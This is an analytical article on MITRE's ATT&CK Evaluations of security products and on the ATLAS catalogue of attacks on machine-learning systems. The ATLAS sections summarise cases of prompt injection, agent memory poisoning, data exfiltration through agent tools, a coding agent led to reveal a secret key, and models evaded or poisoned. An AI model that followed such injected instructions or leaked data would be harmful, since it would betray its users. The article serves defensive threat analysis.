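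The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since tried the approach on 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs, and reported that the rules' ATT&CK mappings alone didn't show how thorough or reliable the detection was. Virkud and colleagues, working outside MITRE, reached a similar conclusion. MITRE's own tests of security products also suggest that techniques are too coarse a measure.

A second CTID study applied the same measures to the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. CTID found that high technique coverage could hide missing implementations as well as detections that were easy to evade or prone to false alarms.

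Volt Typhoon is hard for detection rules to catch because it avoids custom tools, as an analyst notes in MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. Its commands may look like an administrator's. The group went undetected for more than 300 days at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. It is still active, and *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a three-year operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks.

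## ATT&CK Evaluations: testing security products against the same attack

MITRE runs a programme called ATT&CK Evaluations, in which it attacks competing security products in the same way. This gives buyers a better idea of whether a product would catch a real intruder, which they can't learn from the technique tags on its rules. Frank Duff, one of the Fort Meade defenders, led the programme in its early years.

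MITRE (2018) announced the programme's first results, covering seven vendors, on 29 November 2018. The programme's website, when it was run by an offshoot called MITRE Engenuity, labelled the first round "Enterprise 2018". Infosecurity Magazine says the programme began in 2019, possibly because five more vendors joined the first round later.

### How a round works

Vendors volunteer for the test and pay for it, according to MITRE (2020). MITRE first chooses one or more real attackers to imitate. The first round used APT3, a Chinese group, and the second used APT29, a Russian one. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how three teams then prepare the test. Analysts study public reports and malware samples, break the group's behaviour down into techniques, and arrange them into a complete intrusion with a believable purpose. Developers write the attack tools and build a network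 of computers to attack. The third team works out what traces each step leaves, and therefore what a product should be able to detect.

Vendors know in advance which attacker MITRE will imitate. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test" for this reason. The vendors install their products on the test network, and then MITRE runs the whole attack. In this part of the test the products must not block anything, because blocking the first step would leave no later steps to measure.

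For every step, MITRE records how much the product understood. Here is how the scale would apply to one step of the accountant's break-in, when PowerShell downloads the remote-control program:

| Category | What the product did |
|---|---|
| None | Recorded nothing |
| Telemetry | Recorded the download without judging it |
| General | Flagged the download as malicious but gave no explanation |
| Tactic | Also identified the attacker's goal, Command and Control |
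| Technique | Also identified the method, Ingress Tool Transfer |

MITRE adds a note if the alert came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings. Vendors can make such changes after the first run, by writing new detection logic or adjusting what the analyst sees on screen, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. MITRE then runs a separate protection test, with attacks the vendors haven't seen, in which the products are allowed to block the attacker. MITRE records the step at which each product stopped the attack, if it did.

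MITRE publishes all of this for each product, step by step, but refuses to rank the products. In *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, its guide for vendors, MITRE Engenuity promised that there would be no "scores, rankings, or ratings". A reasonable argument for this policy is that a bank with its own investigators may want a product that records everything, while a small firm may prefer one that raises a few reliable alerts. But someone still has to compare the products. A week after the first results came out, Perotti and Pinch (2018) reported in *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Data* that they couldn't find an easy way to compare them, and published their own comparison. MITRE added a side-by-side display with the second round.

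### Visibility and analytic coverage

Two measures in the results are easy to confuse. Visibility is the share of steps that a product recorded at all. Analytic coverage is the share that it identified as part of an attack, which includes detections in any category above telemetry.

Suppose two products face the five steps of the accountant's break-in. Product A records four of them and raises an alarm on two. Product B records only two, but raises an alarm on both.

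| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Analytic coverage, out of all steps | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Analytic coverage, out of recorded steps | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |

Vendors generally quote analytic coverage as a share of all steps. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough outside analysis of the results, calculates it as a share of only the steps the product recorded. This measures how well a product interprets its own data, but it has to be read alongside visibility, because on its own it gives Product B a perfect score even though Product B missed three of the five steps.

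Product A's two silent records won't alert anyone, but an investigator who starts from one of the product's alarms can use them to work out what else the intruder did, as the blue team did at Fort Meade. Some behaviour is also hard to flag without flagging ordinary work. Employees and their software collect email all day, for example. In the round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, products recorded 95.2% of the steps in which the attacker collected email, but identified only 37.5% of those as malicious.

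A product that raised an alarm about everything would do very well on both measures. Shen and colleagues complained that the results up to 2022 didn't include the number of false alarms, which largely determines how many people a company needs to run the product. MITRE began recording the number of alerts in 2024.

### Several winners from the same results

Vendors began using the first results in their marketing the day after they came out. SentinelOne (2018) announced that its product had caught the attack at all 20 stages with no delayed detections. Carbon Black (2018) also announced no delayed detections. A few days later, CrowdStrike (2018) declared its product the top performer, citing its number of "proactive" detections. The following March, in *MITRE evaluation highlights industry-leading EDR capabilities in Windows Defender ATP*, Microsoft's Mayor (2019) complained that participants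 were claiming victory in "aggressive marketing campaigns", but also described Microsoft's capabilities as superior.

These claims don't necessarily contradict each other, because a product can be the fastest without raising the most alarms. With no official ranking, each vendor could choose the measure on which it did best.

Later claims of 100% were harder to tell apart. MITRE divides each attack into steps and each step into substeps, and a vendor can count either. The vendor can also count recorded activity or only alarms, and can use results from before or after the configuration change. The examples below come from Shen and colleagues, Techzine, and announcements by Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and CrowdStrike.

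| Round | Vendor | Claim | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CrowdStrike | 100% detection coverage | Counted 20 steps. Of the 174 substeps, it missed 22 and raised alarms on 64 |
| 2023 | Palo Alto Networks | 100% technique-level detection | Counted without delayed alerts or configuration changes |
| 2023 | CrowdStrike and Microsoft | 100% coverage | Counted some activity that the products had recorded but not raised an alert about |
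| 2025 | Sophos | 100% detection | Counted 90 substeps after the configuration change, 86 of them identified at technique level |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | 100% detection and protection | Left out one protection test, which MITRE had discarded for every vendor |

CrowdStrike's 2020 claim is the most misleading of these. Measured by substeps, its product saw 87% of the attack but raised an alarm on only 37%. Few buyers would notice from the advertisements how the 2023 claims differ, but the difference determines whether an analyst hears about an attack while it is happening.

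Two products that detect everything can still create very different amounts of work for analysts. In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike's product produced a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos's produced hundreds, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Many of the Sophos alerts had medium or low priority, so the product might have hidden some of them from the analyst. MITRE also ran a test in which all the activity was harmless, and products from Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet blocked some of it.

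After the 2024 round, Forrester's Allie Mellen warned buyers to distrust any claim of 100%. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), Mellen said a vendor making one was probably showing only its favourable results, using settings no real company could tolerate, or treating a learning exercise as a competition. The 2024 round had given some grounds for suspecting unrealistic settings. MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic, and some vendors responded by turning all kinds of noise into alerts, Techzine reported. William Booth, who ran the evaluations for MITRE, said some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*.

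### What four rounds showed about the products

Shen and colleagues analysed about 16,400 detection results from the first four rounds, in which 37 vendors took part. They concentrated on the third and fourth rounds, labelled 2020 and 2022, because MITRE had changed its categories too much for easy comparison with the earlier rounds.

Between those two rounds, average analytic coverage per technique rose from 69.8% to 85.5%. The weakest products also caught up somewhat. AhnLab's visibility, for example, rose from about 52% to 76%. The researchers also scored how much detail the products gave, with one point for telemetry and up to four for naming the technique, and expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum. The median technique scored 50% in the APT29 round, equivalent to an unexplained alarm, and 88% by 2022.

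The products probably did get better, but nobody can tell from the scores by how much. MITRE imitated different attackers in each round, and its technology chief, Charles Clancy, has said that the results shouldn't be used as a benchmark over time. Techzine puts the average detection score at 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, so either the products stopped improving or the test got harder as they improved.

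Another weakness of the score for detail is that a product that already raised an alarm could double its score for that step by adding the right ATT&CK label, without detecting anything new. Jarno Niemelä of the vendor F-Secure said in MITRE's 2020 announcement that the company had built ATT&CK categories into its products before the test, and that the test had then helped it improve its detection coverage. The added categories show a vendor adopting ATT&CK's vocabulary, and the improved coverage, if Niemelä is right, shows that the test also affected what a product could detect.

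In the 2022 round, all 30 products recorded every use of 15 techniques, though not every product necessarily raised an alarm. Most of these techniques involved looking up or changing a computer's settings and services, and six belonged to the Discovery tactic, in which an intruder explores a system.

The strangest result was for Archive Collected Data, a technique in which an attacker packs up files before stealing them. Every product recorded it in 2020, but only one of the 30 did in 2022. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of procedure and conclude that techniques are "too coarse-grained" to measure coverage. They suggest counting general types of implementation instead, much as CTID's coverage calculator later did.

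A single technique is weak evidence for this. The 2022 attack had 109 substeps for 46 techniques, so a technique's score depended on two or three substeps on average, and one unusual procedure could sharply lower it. But a buyer who reads the results by technique has the same problem. Someone who saw the perfect score in 2020 would have expected the product to record the technique two years later, and would almost certainly have been wrong.

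The researchers also looked at when products blocked an attack. One protection test in the 2022 round closely resembled the accountant's break-in, from the emailed Word document to the change that let the malware survive a restart. Of the 22 products tested, 19 had blocked the attack by the time Word downloaded and ran the malware, two blocked it later, and one didn't block it at all.

Products did much worse when MITRE gave them only a fragment of an attack. In a test with two steps, copying the contents of the main disk and the registry, 12 of the 22 products stopped the attacker. An administrator might have a good reason to do either, so without the earlier part of the intrusion, the products had little evidence of an attack. On Linux, 9 of 17 products blocked an attack much like those that most products had stopped on Windows.

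### Why vendors joined and then left

For several years the evaluations were the clearest sign that ATT&CK could change how companies test products. Dozens of competing firms paid MITRE to attack their products with techniques from its catalogue and publish what the products missed, but participation then fell sharply. The later figures below come from an Infosecurity Magazine report, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026).

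| Round | Participating vendors | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | Shen and colleagues |
| 2019 | 21 | Shen and colleagues |
| 2020 | 29 | Shen and colleagues |
| 2022 | 30 | Shen and colleagues |
| 2023 | 30 (29 by Techzine's count) | Poireault |
| 2024 | 19 | Poireault |
| 2025 | 11 | Poireault |

Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would not take part in that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to spend their resources on their products. SentinelOne (2025) otherwise praised the programme highly, with one qualification: "Done right, nothing has come close". Microsoft was still advertising its evaluation results in December 2024.

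Critics thought the vendors had been buying publicity. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike who once worked at Microsoft, wrote on LinkedIn that the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on "PR wins, not real security improvements". CrowdStrike took part that year and advertised its 100% results. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck called the tests a distraction from building better products.

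In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine, Clancy accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that participation took a lot of vendors' time and staff. Clancy said MITRE tried to make each round harder than the last, and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". The annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed over the previous couple of years. In a more reassuring account for MITRE, Trifiletti attributes the changing numbers to "the natural tempo of the program".

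The difficulty of the evaluations may explain why many of the smaller vendors left. In 2024 about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack, according to Techzine, and few companies would pay to publish another result like that. The 2024 design also exaggerated some failures, because a product that missed one step could automatically fail a later step that depended on it.

But Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% technique-level detection in both 2023 and 2024, so it is very unlikely to have left because of poor results. It more likely left because it had little left to gain. Another perfect score would have taken just as much engineering time and impressed fewer people, while a lower one would have given its rivals material for their marketing. None of the three companies has said this publicly, but it fits both their stated reason and Gofman's complaint. A vendor that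 valued the test mainly as a way to find weaknesses would have had more reason to stay as the test got harder.

Each departure also made the results less useful to buyers. A company choosing between Microsoft and CrowdStrike couldn't compare them in the 2024 round, which CrowdStrike skipped, or in the 2025 round, which Microsoft skipped. Techzine reports that the average score in 2025 was almost 100% after the weaker participants had left, so the detection scores showed little difference between the 11 remaining products.

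That was a pity, because the 2025 test was more realistic in several ways. MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks its way into companies' accounts, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. MITRE (2025) announced that the test attacked cloud systems for the first time and included the Reconnaissance tactic. The test network also had computers without security software, as a contractor's laptop might be, and Forrester found that these were a blind spot for many products. MITRE dropped one protection test, in which an attacker changed which login systems trust each other, because legitimate administration looked too similar.

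Forrester still considered the evaluations worthwhile because they let buyers see inside products they otherwise couldn't. It also reported that many of the security staff it speaks to struggle to interpret the results, because there is so much data and MITRE won't say which outcomes are better.

### The 2026 round and a British rival

MITRE redesigned the test for 2026. In its programme for *RSAC Conference 2026*, a security industry event in March, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common score would be a large change, because MITRE spent years telling vendors there would be none. It should make it harder for each vendor to claim 100% by its own measure, although vendors will surely turn any official score into a ranking. By "no vendor-controlled results", MITRE presumably means that it will restrict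 vendors' ability to adjust their products during the test or choose what counts as a detection, but it doesn't explain the phrase in the announcement.

Clancy also planned to bring back the vendor forum, and MITRE has invited outsiders to help shape the test's design and metrics. Vendors are well placed to spot the impractical parts of a test, but they also benefit from a test they can pass, so MITRE will have to decide which complaints to act on.

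At least one company, the security firm Field Effect, has come back after taking part in 2024. It announced in May that it would enter the 2026 evaluations without tuning its product for the scenario (Field Effect, 2026). MITRE had published no results from the 2026 enterprise round by early December 2026; it had released the 2025 results on 10 December 2025.

Meanwhile, some of the larger vendors have gone to another tester. On 15 September 2026, SE Labs, a testing company in London, launched the PIVOT (Precise Insight and Visibility of Tactics) programme. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined, and all five have taken part in MITRE's evaluations before. SE Labs started the test attacks in July, planned to finish in October, and expects to publish the results in January 2027.

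Like MITRE's test, PIVOT imitates known attackers through a whole intrusion. It measures how far the attacker got as well as what the product detected. But according to *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, SE Labs keeps the attackers' names secret until testing is over. Vendors can't prepare for a particular group, which should make the results a better guide to how a product would handle an unannounced attack. SE Labs also promises to compare products directly and will let analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication.

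Some of the same incentives remain. Vendors choose whether to enter, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. SE Labs ran a pilot first and kept the results private. It announced that Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot, but neither is among the five vendors it has named for the public test. It has described those five as some of the participants, so others may still appear.

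Palo Alto Networks' decision to join PIVOT casts some doubt on its explanation for leaving MITRE's test, since PIVOT also takes engineers' time. Its priorities may have changed in a year, or it may prefer the new test. Clancy told Poireault that MITRE welcomed vendors' "continued investment in independent security testing". Microsoft and SentinelOne, the other two companies that withdrew in 2025, aren't among PIVOT's named participants.

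## From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released on 22 October 2020 with 11 other organisations. Adversarial machine learning (ML) is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Two Six Labs, a research company that took part, lists its other partners as Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

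MITRE's *Contributors* page lists 13 people from Microsoft, the largest group, and five from MITRE. One of the 13 is Blake Strom, who had led the work on ATT&CK at MITRE.

### Interviews with 28 organisations

The case for the matrix rested largely on interviews by Microsoft staff. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer who built the ML models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 organisations said the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on ML. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and thought attacks on ML looked futuristic.

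Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which announced the matrix, reported that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The interview paper gives the same figure in its introduction but 22 out of 25 in its findings, because three government bodies didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The shares are nearly the same (89% and 88%), so the error matters little.

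A second slip is more serious. Microsoft quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool a model. MITRE's page for the project misstated this as 30% of cyberattacks, which is a much bolder prediction.

The interviews are better evidence that security teams lacked knowledge and tools than that they lacked a shared vocabulary. Siva Kumar and colleagues inferred that a catalogue was needed because analysts had ATT&CK for ordinary attacks but nothing similar for ML. They proposed extending ATT&CK and asked researchers to register each new attack there. Five of the paper's eight authors went on to contribute to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* described the matrix as a first attempt at a vocabulary for attacks on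 ML.

The analyst who worried about phishing may have had the right priorities for 2020. But the interviews also suggest that organisations were poor judges of which attacks on ML to fear. Ten said they would be hurt most by poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had manipulated into posting abuse. None chose an attack on the software that ML systems depend on, but in December 2022 an attacker carried one out by publishing a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular ML toolkit.

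The sample was small, included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. Since 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, other companies may have known even less. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites later interviews in which Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness among 72 participants, because practitioners put working features ahead of security. A catalogue can inform people who want to secure a model, but it does little to change those priorities.

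ATT&CK started with better evidence than the ML matrix but fewer supporters. It came out of the Fort Meade exercises and years of real intrusions, and hardly anyone responded when MITRE published it. The ML matrix had 13 organisations behind it from the first day and a format analysts already knew, but it didn't grow out of similar exercises and had far fewer real attacks to draw on. An early MITRE description of ATLAS lists "the state of the possible from academic research" among its sources.

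### What ATLAS borrowed

Microsoft chose the ATT&CK format so that security analysts wouldn't have to learn a new one. It had also found that attackers combine ordinary methods, such as phishing, with attacks on machine learning models, so the matrix had to describe both.

MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with its own website. According to the release notes from MITRE (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics and several techniques came from version 9 of ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix. Those 14 were all the tactics the Enterprise matrix had at the time. The two new tactics are now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

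ATLAS again has 16 tactics, after having fewer for a time. Creation dates in MITRE's July 2026 data file suggest that MITRE wrote its own versions of ten ATT&CK tactics in January 2022 and left out the other four until it had a use for them. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access returned in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. These additions fit the way AI products changed, since an assistant connected to a company's mail and files may have passwords to steal, while an image classifier has none.

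The tactics ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK also need to be kept up to date. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026 but did not split the ATLAS version. The July ATLAS file still lists TA0005 as that tactic's ATT&CK equivalent, although TA0005 now refers only to Stealth.

### Getting access to a model

AI Model Access has four techniques, which differ in how much of the model the attacker can reach:

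| Technique | Identifier | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | AML.T0040 | Send inputs to the model and read its answers | Researchers queried public translation services and used the answers to train a copy |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | AML.T0047 | Use a product that has the model inside it | Researchers studied the malware detector made by the security firm Cylance |
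| Physical Environment Access | AML.T0041 | Change what a camera or other sensor picks up | Somebody could put a sticker on a road sign to mislead a self-driving car |
| Full AI Model Access | AML.T0044 | Examine the model's internals | Somebody could download a model that its maker has published |

An attacker's level of access affects which attacks are practical. An attacker with the whole model can calculate which small change to an input would alter the model's answer. One who can only send queries has to find such a change by trial and error, which takes longer and may attract attention.

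This tactic differs from most in ATT&CK because the attacker may have done nothing wrong yet. The older text of AML.T0040, in a copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes "legitimate access to the inference API", the interface through which programs query a model. An attacker who has paid for an account looks like any other customer, so a detection engineer can do little with the technique on its own. It is more useful to a company deciding how much of a model to expose, or to a red team deciding what its simulated attacker should be allowed to know.

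The other new tactic, AI Attack Staging, covers what the attacker does to prepare. In the first ATLAS case study, AML.CS0000, researchers tried to get spyware's network traffic past an ML detector. They read a published paper to learn how such detectors work and obtained a dataset of about 60 million packet headers, the labels at the front of network messages. They then carried out three staging steps:

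- They trained a substitute model that caught about 99% of the malicious traffic.
- They removed header fields that the spyware didn't normally need.
- They tested the altered headers on a model and adjusted them until it let them through.

Finally, they used the altered traffic against the detector, which judged it harmless with more than 80% confidence.

An attacker can do much of this preparation on a private computer, where the target cannot see it. MITRE acknowledges in the tactic's description that this makes some techniques hard to prevent. As with ATT&CK, a coverage count would therefore include techniques that no product on the target's network can record.

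The order of the columns can also mislead. AI Attack Staging is thirteenth of the 16, after Collection, although these researchers began staging before they touched their target. The position makes more sense for an intruder who breaks into a network, collects a model or its data, and then uses them to prepare an attack.

### Slow growth, then fast

Secondary sources give conflicting totals for ATLAS, so the first three rows below come from MITRE's release notes. The last row is a count from the July data file.

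| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (data version 2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | Up to 68 |

The number of case studies is a maximum, correct only if MITRE has used every number from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067. MITRE changed the catalogue after May, since the file contains case studies dated 31 July, although its header still gives 27 May as the last modification date. The catalogue has 178 techniques and sub-techniques in total, somewhat more than the roughly 170 that CyberDefenders gave for the May release.

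In the 51 months to September 2025, ATLAS gained 36 techniques, or about 0.7 a month. In the next ten months it gained 35, or 3.5 a month. About half of those 35 had arrived by the November 2025 release, if Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* is right that the release had 84 techniques.

ATLAS releases used to be irregular. MITRE's update list shows updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with gaps of up to seven months. ATLAS now has monthly releases, while ATT&CK had two releases in 2026, in April and October.

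More frequent releases shorten only the wait between MITRE writing an entry and publishing it. Of the five case studies dated 31 July 2026, four describe attacks that MITRE dates to between June and September 2025, so they took at least ten months to reach the catalogue. The fifth, which describes how Microsoft researchers got Anthropic's coding agent to reveal a secret key, took eight weeks.

### Who supplies the entries

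Much of the recent growth came through Secure AI, a CTID project that began in 2024. CTID's members contribute to ATLAS's development and, by funding CTID, pay for part of it. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for the phase that ended in April 2026. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Several others, including AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, sell security products or services.

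The project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, about a quarter of the July total if MITRE has kept them all. It also contributed to more than 20 case studies and ten defences, which ATLAS calls mitigations. The project also worked on how information reaches MITRE. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) presented a way to report AI incidents, and the later phase made it easier for outsiders to propose changes to the catalogue.

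Another large contribution came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, systems in which a model can use tools and take actions for a user. Zenity had already published its own AI Agents Attack Matrix, and MITRE worked with the company to adapt entries from it. The collaboration added seven techniques and seven sub-techniques to the September 2025 release, or 14 of the 15 new entries listed in MITRE's release notes.

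ATLAS previously had no precise names for the techniques in these entries. Two of the techniques in the brochure attack, Data from AI Services and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, came from the work with Zenity. Other entries cover planting false memories in an agent and changing its configuration so that it keeps misbehaving.

People outside these partnerships can submit case studies too. The security company Trend Micro announced its submission, AML.CS0028, as the first in ATLAS to document an attack on AI infrastructure through cloud services and containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The announcement also promoted Trend Micro's AI-powered security platform.

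### When the vendor names the threat

There is a good argument for letting vendors help, since they are among the few organisations that pay people to attack AI agents. A catalogue limited to published break-ins would have been of little use to companies already using these agents. ATT&CK also relies on vendors, such as Volexity, which reported the Wi-Fi intrusion. But Volexity was describing what an intruder had done to a customer. A vendor that demonstrates an attack itself chooses the attack as well as how to report it, and has a commercial reason to choose one its product can stop.

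Vendors can also influence how finely the catalogue divides a threat. Discover AI Agent Configuration, one of the techniques adapted from Zenity's matrix, has sub-techniques for finding out which data an agent can search, which tools it has and what triggers it. These may not deserve separate entries under the tests in ATT&CK's design paper, since an attacker who can read the agent's configuration could learn all three at once. One argument for the division is that an attacker who wants to send data out cares most about the tools. But the division also lets an agent-security vendor claim coverage of four entries instead of one.

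The July 2026 case studies show how much ATLAS depends on the security industry. All five describe exercises in which the attackers were researchers from SafeBreach, Pillar Security (with Fujitsu), Palo Alto Networks, Radware and Microsoft. Commercial motives don't make their findings false. Microsoft reported the coding-agent flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix six days later. The fix is good evidence that the weakness was real, but much weaker evidence that criminals were likely to exploit it.

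MITRE has some safeguards. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE checked whether the first entries worked against ML systems in actual use, and MITRE still controls what it publishes. The banks in Secure AI are also a useful counterweight, because they buy security products and gain nothing from a longer list of threats. The website automatically checks uploaded case study files, according to the project's readme, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms. But that check only covers the file's format.

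MITRE introduced the maturity labels in the same release as the agent techniques. They are the most useful safeguard for readers, because a company can give a "feasible" technique less weight than a "realized" one. But a vendor's own demonstration is enough for a technique to be labeled "demonstrated", so the label shows what kind of evidence exists but not whether it is independent.

ATLAS case studies name whoever carried out the attack, when that is known. Technique entries in the July file give dates, the kinds of system affected and a maturity label, but not who proposed the technique. ATT&CK credits contributors on its technique pages, including the two people who helped with Wi-Fi Networks. A seller of agent security helped write the ATLAS entry for Discover AI Agent Configuration, but a buyer can't tell that from the file.

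## What the ATLAS case studies are evidence of

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as either an incident (an attack by a real adversary) or an exercise (an attack by researchers or a red team). EC-Council says ATLAS has "57 real-world case studies", but researchers carried out most of the attacks in them.

### Fourteen incidents in the first 45 case studies

Fewer than half of the case studies in the 2026.07 release of ATLAS are incidents. Of the first 45, AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0044, MITRE (2026) labels 14 as incidents (31%) and 31 as exercises. The five newest, dated 31 July, are also exercises, which makes 14 incidents out of 50. The release has at most 68 case studies, so even if the other 18 were all incidents, the share would be 32 out of 68, or 47%.

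The share of case studies that are incidents has hardly changed over time. Four of the first 13 were incidents, and so were four of the 12 that MITRE added in November and December 2025.

The 14 incidents fall into three groups, though some could go in more than one:

| What the attackers did | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to fool or corrupt a model | 7 | Shanghai tax fraud, ID.me benefit fraud, Tay, phishing sites with altered logos, VirusTotal, ProKYC, Skynet |
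| Attacked the software, accounts or files around a model | 5 | ShadowRay, PyTorch, stolen logins for cloud models, malicious models on Hugging Face, Clearview AI |
| Used an AI service to help attack something else | 2 | SesameOp, LAMEHUG |

The Clearview AI case looks mislabelled as an incident. Researchers at the company spiderSilk registered an account on a badly configured code repository and found passwords and video samples. MITRE names those researchers as the attackers, so by its own distinction the case was closer to an exercise.

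An attack on an AI system led to clear harm in only three of the seven cases in the first row: the tax fraud, the ID.me fraud and Tay. The phishing sites got past one model, but the rest of the system caught them. Skynet was unfinished malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI malware-analysis tools, and the injection failed on the models that Check Point's researchers tried. The ProKYC entry explains how criminals could use a deepfake tool that was on sale, but doesn't describe a particular fraud. In the VirusTotal case, somebody flooded a malware-sharing site with altered copies of one ransomware program, but the entry doesn't show that this damaged a model.

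Even the ID.me case is a doubtful example of fooling a model. A man collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits under stolen identities, using forged driving licences with photos of himself in wigs. He wore the same wig for the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. The face match was correct, since both photos showed him, but the check failed because it accepted a forged licence.

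### Six attacks and what they show

The largest loss from fooling a model in these 45 case studies came from the Shanghai tax fraud. Two people set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients through the local government's tax system. They got past the system's face check with a "camera hijack", which fed the software prepared images instead of the live picture. According to MITRE, they started in 2018 and collected $77 million. That is what the whole scheme earned, and only the face check involved an attack on a model. The rest was ordinary invoice fraud. MITRE credits the report to a security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group and cites one newspaper article. The case is good evidence that criminals will attack a model when it blocks a profitable fraud.

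In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan organised a campaign to tweet abuse at Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Tay began abusing other people, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours and apologised. The attack involved no break-in, and every step targeted the model. The evidence is strong because Microsoft reported the attack on its own product. But Tay is a poor guide to poisoning today, since most chatbots no longer learn directly from the people talking to them.

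In an exercise, researchers at Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's malware detector by adding a string of characters to the end of each file. The same string worked on different files, so an attacker could have reused it without understanding the model. The whole attack was on the model. Skylight published the result itself, and MITRE records no harm. The exercise shows that a security product on the market had a serious weakness, but not that any criminal exploited it.

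The phishing sites with altered logos are closer to what researchers in adversarial machine learning usually study. Some phishing detectors check whether a website looks like a well-known brand's, so real attackers made small changes to the logos by hand. Norton's researchers found these pages in the logs of a commercial detector, in a case MITRE dates to December 2022. The pages evaded the model that looked for copied brands, but other parts of the detector flagged them, so the attack as a whole failed.

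ShadowRay was an attack on Ray, free software that spreads AI work across many computers, and it didn't require fooling a model. Anyone who can reach Ray's job interface can run code on those computers without a password, and some companies had left the interface open to the internet. The security company Oligo reported that unknown attackers had been exploiting this for at least seven months, which gave them access to computing power and valuable information. Oligo estimated that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion, but that figure is not the amount stolen.

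Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputes that the missing password check is a flaw, because it designed Ray for use inside a protected network. Either way, a company could have prevented the attack with the ordinary defence of keeping Ray off the public internet, without knowing anything about attacks on models.

SesameOp is a backdoor that Microsoft's incident responders found in July 2025 in a network where intruders had been for months. To avoid attracting attention, its makers sent it commands through an OpenAI service for building AI assistants. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes the service as a "storage or relay mechanism" from which the malware fetched commands to run. To a defender, this traffic could look like an employee's program using OpenAI.

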